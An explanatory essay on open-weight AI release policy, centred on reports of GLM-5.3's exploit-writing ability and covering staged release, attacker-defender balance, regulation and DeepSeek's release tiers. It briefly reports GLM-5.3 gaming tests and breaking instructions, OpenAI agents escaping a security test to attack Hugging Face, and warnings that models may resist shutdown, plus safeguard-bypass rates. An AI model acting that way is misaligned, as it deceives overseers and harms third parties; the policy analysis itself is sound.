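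Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 percent) when working on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web-page code, while Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 percent). These rates are too close to say which model is better. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in four cases. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports six such cases for Mythos and none for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

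In another test, Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took eight hours and cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, and it required 20 minutes of a person's attention. Someone who knew less than Anthropic's researchers might have needed more than 20 minutes, or might not have known what to ask.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, but they failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After the researchers altered the weights, GLM-5.3 refused only 6 percent of harmful requests. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do.

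Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's. Tom's Hardware finds the weak safeguards unsurprising, since altered versions of open models are common, and adds that running the full GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power. Both points are fair, but a gang can rent computing power, and the 20-dollar exploit came from the smaller model. Others have also tested GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multistage attacks and, in separate tests, break its instructions.

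For a gang without an exploit writer, the evidence now suggests a real marginal risk. Its size is uncertain because the tests ran on isolated systems and nobody has published a count of real attacks that would have failed without GLM-5.3. The finding does not carry over to other open models. According to The Decoder, in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading US models at developing exploits, though its safeguards did nothing to stop it from trying. Evidence about hacking is also of little use for judging the risk of biological misuse, which also requires materials and laboratory skill.

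### What withholding a model achieves

Keeping a dangerous model private protects against misuse by outsiders only until someone else releases an equally capable one. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. If OpenAI had cancelled gpt-oss, attackers would have had a substitute within weeks.

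In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. In what became known as staged release, it then published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

The staged release gave researchers time to measure what each increase in size added. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size added little credibility. OpenAI also built a program that recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

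But people outside OpenAI were able to train similar models. Connor Leahy, who later co-founded EleutherAI, trained a copy as a student in Munich and decided not to release it. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, which they said cost about 50,000 dollars in cloud computing. This made a similar model available after six months, while OpenAI withheld its own weights for nearly nine.

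A delay of a few months can still be valuable if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open model of similar ability arrived about five months later. Fixes for these vulnerabilities will keep protecting people who install them. Without such a programme, withholding the model would only have postponed the problem.

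The delay can vary because developers can build on earlier releases. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama models. If several leading developers held back their weights, others would have less to build on and the delay might be longer. The delay would not last indefinitely, because other developers could still copy closed models through distillation.

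Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and at first gave access only to chosen security partners, a form of staged release. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, says in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) that, as far as they know, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds before. The weights were available by the time of Anthropic's report, about six weeks after the announcement. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in stages and had smaller versions to learn from at each one. Six weeks is enough to fix some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install an update.

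### Attackers and defenders

A model that finds flaws in a program can help the owner repair them as well as help a thief exploit them. Hugging Face used open models when its systems were attacked in July 2026. A company in that position may not want to send its private logs to the provider of a closed model. A closed model may also refuse to examine malicious code, because it is hard to verify that the person asking is a defender.

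The intruders in that attack were OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of a security test. OpenAI had not released their weights, so keeping weights private does not prevent every kind of harm from a capable model. But it meant someone could still shut the agents down, which would be much harder if thousands of strangers had copies of the weights.

Open models also reach defenders whom companies leave out of their access programmes. Project Glasswing gave access to trusted partners, and a large bank is more likely to be chosen for such a programme than a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program. For them, an open model may be the only capable one they can use without restrictions to look for flaws in their software.

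Still, attackers probably gain more in the short term. An intruder needs only one working exploit, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine. The 20-dollar exploit used flaws that were already public, so it threatened people who had not yet updated their software. Over several years the advantage could shift toward defenders, as developers use the same models to check code before they publish it. That possibility is a good reason to give defenders early access, but a weaker reason to publish the weights on the same day.

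### Control over capable models

Many supporters of open release worry less about criminals than about a few companies controlling a technology that everyone uses. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do for users, while people who have an open model's weights can choose differently. They add that if most applications depend on the same model, those applications may all fail in the same way.

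This dependence affected customers outside the United States in June 2026, when the US government limited access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to US citizens and Anthropic suspended Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day. A company that had built on GLM's weights could keep using them whatever the US or Chinese government decided.

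Open weights let far more people use and alter a model than could make one. Someone with a copy still depends on a well-funded developer for the next version. Open models therefore limit what closed developers can charge or forbid, but they do not make users as powerful as those developers.

In July 2026 supporters of open release published a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Anthropic refused to sign it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposes a blanket ban on open weights. Someone can accept most open releases and still want to stop a few. Fasano and colleagues likewise acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, although they criticise how Zhipu released it. The practical disagreement is over who should decide which models are too dangerous, and on what evidence.

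### Law and policy

US policy has mostly favoured open release. In 2023 President Biden ordered a study of the risks and benefits of open weights, and in 2024 the Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor open models for evidence of danger rather than restrict them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly so that other countries would build on American ones. The restrictions of June 2026 applied to closed models. A US rule on American weights would have no direct effect on Zhipu's.

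The European Union's AI Act lets developers skip some of the required documentation if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open licence, though they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the dangers whether or not the weights are public.

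That threshold can miss capable models. Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token, so its pre-training took about

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or less than a third of the limit. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit, but it has to identify the danger first. Once the weights are public, a fine or an order to stop distributing them cannot remove the copies.

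Chinese rules have mainly covered online services for the public in China, so companies could publish weights abroad with little oversight, according to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. It cites an October 2026 SemiAnalysis count in which only 3.6 percent (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results. Many of these models may have been small or specialised, with little potential for harm, but the share is still low.

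Official attitudes in China have begun to change. In September 2026 the national committee for AI security standards issued a third version of its safety framework, which warned for the first time that the most powerful models might evade safeguards and resist being switched off. Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with deliberately reduced hacking ability. If those reductions survive fine-tuning, this could be a useful compromise between releasing a model in full and not releasing it at all, but the article includes no test results.

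### DeepSeek's conditions for release

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risk (《DeepSeek AI 系统性风险管理政策摘要》, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek will place each new model in one of three levels for each area, so a model with average scores overall can still face the strictest conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

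| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the relevant safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the red lines, reduce the risks, test without guardrails, get approval and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Get approval and document a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

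A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. According to Inc. Russia, if DeepSeek cannot show a sufficient margin at L3, it may delay a model's release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will approve downloads separately from access through its own servers. It could therefore sell access to a model without publishing the weights. DeepSeek has not said that it will withhold any particular model.

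TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models intended for download without its online service's safeguards, since the weights don't include them. By itself, this is a weaker test than OpenAI's for gpt-oss, in which researchers also trained the model to perform harmful tasks.

A new ethics committee must approve releases at L2 and L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that it will have at least seven members from the company's management, legal, security, product and other teams, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek will judge its own models, as OpenAI did. Outsiders could not check whether the safety margin is "sufficient", because the records are internal and the term does not specify a number. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement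 and on an international discussion that is still developing.

Because the levels are based on marginal risk, the upper limit of L1 rises every time another company releases a stronger open model, and DeepSeek can then publish more under the lightest conditions. GLM-5.3 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Anthropic's harder exploit test, so a somewhat better DeepSeek model might still count as L1 for cyberattacks. The strict conditions would affect DeepSeek only if it overtook Zhipu, and customers who wanted to run a strong model themselves could then use one from Zhipu, Alibaba or Moonshot.
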